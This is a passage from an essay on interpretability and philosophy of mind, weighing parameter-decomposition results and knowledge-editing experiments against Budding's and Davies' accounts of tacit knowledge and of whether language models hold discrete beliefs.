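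The pieces are less independent than one might infer from these numbers. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer search could also find more harmful combinations of "idle" pieces. On a measure where 0 means that the predictions haven't changed, 20 steps of searching produced a score of 0.8 and 320 steps produced 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every such search, because a search can combine many tiny interference effects that would otherwise almost never occur together. That seems reasonable, but then "idle" can only mean "has very little effect in ordinary use".

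Fourteen pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >" when all the others were off, but they failed completely when an adversary could turn the others partly on. A description of the bracket calculation that still works despite interference from the rest of the weights needs many more pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found six pieces that responded to the first character of an emoticon and almost nothing else. They edited one by hand, changing its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, though it had more side effects than ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples, and the researchers say they picked a task that looked easy. Still, they had predicted the result from their interpretation of the piece, which is better evidence for that interpretation than a plausible label.

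This model has 67 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as the largest Gemma 3 model with published sparse autoencoders. Most of its pieces also do things that nobody would call believing, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets.

Even a perfect decomposition might make Clouseau's case look clearer than it is. Suppose a model stores the beliefs about the hotel and the train in separate pieces, and either piece is enough to produce the conclusion. Even if both contribute, the method can mark the hotel piece as important and the train piece as unimportant, because removing the train piece leaves the conclusion unchanged. It could equally do the reverse. Since training rewards marking as few pieces as possible, the method would tend to identify only one of the two contributing beliefs as a cause.

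### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. This requires less than a discrete belief. A system with explicit knowledge of a rule contains a statement of the rule that it can look up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, for whatever reason. Tacit knowledge falls between these. The system contains no statement of the rule, but it has an internal structure that explains why its behaviour fits.

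Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences do. The system must be causally systematic, meaning that when several input-output pairs follow a common pattern, one mechanism produces them all. And the inputs that follow the pattern must share a property that activates this mechanism. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to a dozen differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It has tacit knowledge of where the tower is if all twelve answers come from one mechanism, but it only conforms to the rule if it memorised each answer separately.

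Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition, because their patterns for related inputs, like Smolensky's for coffee, need not share any part. Budding replies that similarity is enough, because a language model places inputs with related meanings close together, and the same mechanism can then process them. But closeness doesn't guarantee this. Llama's response to points on the weekday circle changed abruptly between neighbouring days, so two nearby activations can have quite different effects. Only experiments can show whether similar inputs share a mechanism.

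The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so behaviour can't show which set guides a speaker. Budding answers that we can intervene on the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. If the answers to all twelve questions about the Eiffel Tower depend on a shared mechanism, changing it should change them all, but the model should still place the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. Changing a single memorised answer should affect only the question it belongs to.

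Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one middle layer so that a model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts mostly unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and mentions a later finding by Hase and colleagues that edits work about as well in layers other than the one where the fact seemed to be stored.

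Linear algebra helps explain that finding. For any matrix M and any key **k** of length 1, adding (**v**′ − M**k**)**k**ᵀ makes the matrix return **v**′ for that key, however it produced its old answer. A successful edit is therefore little evidence about whether the old fact was a separate part of the weights. The survival of other facts is also unsurprising, because in 4,096 dimensions a random key typically has an overlap of about 0.016 with the edited one, so its answer changes by less than 2% as much as the edited key's. The spread to paraphrases is more informative, because it suggests that differently worded questions produce nearly the same key at that layer, which is evidence for the shared mechanism Davies required.

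The same calculation counts against the original argument about shared weights. The edit changes nearly every entry of the matrix, and every entry also helps store other associations, yet the other answers hardly change. As with activations, sharing resources doesn't by itself prevent one item from changing without the others.

Tacit knowledge may still not be belief. Budding sets aside whether it counts as knowledge, and notes that people can use a belief for many purposes, whereas tacit knowledge tends to work only in particular circumstances. GPT-2's link from Woods to golf is more like tacit knowledge, because the model didn't need it when the question was reversed.

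### Discrete thoughts from shared weights

Goodfire, a company that does much of the research on parameter decomposition, describes activations as a model's "thoughts" and its parameters as the code that produces them. Discrete thoughts don't require code with a separate part for each one. A pocket calculator's display is discrete, for example, even though the same circuits produce all its answers.

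Conversely, a matrix with perpendicular keys stores each association separately, but a cue that combines two keys returns the sum of their values. If those values overlap, the resulting activation is a blend.

When Ramsey and colleagues made their concession about a hidden discrete code, they meant a code for the propositions a network has stored. Features found in activations are not such a code, however cleanly they separate. A critic who wants to use the concession has to find discrete parts in the weights, or in lasting dispositions that depend on them, and show that these parts correspond to propositions.

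Network A would be a good test case because it has fewer weights than one of the toy networks that Braun and colleagues decomposed, and anyone could retrain it from the published list of propositions. But its correct prediction for "Cats have legs" suggests that it had learned something general about how cats resemble dogs. The simplest parts of its weights might then encode a few such regularities, each of which helps with many propositions. In that case its weights would have discrete parts, but none of them would be the belief that dogs have fur.
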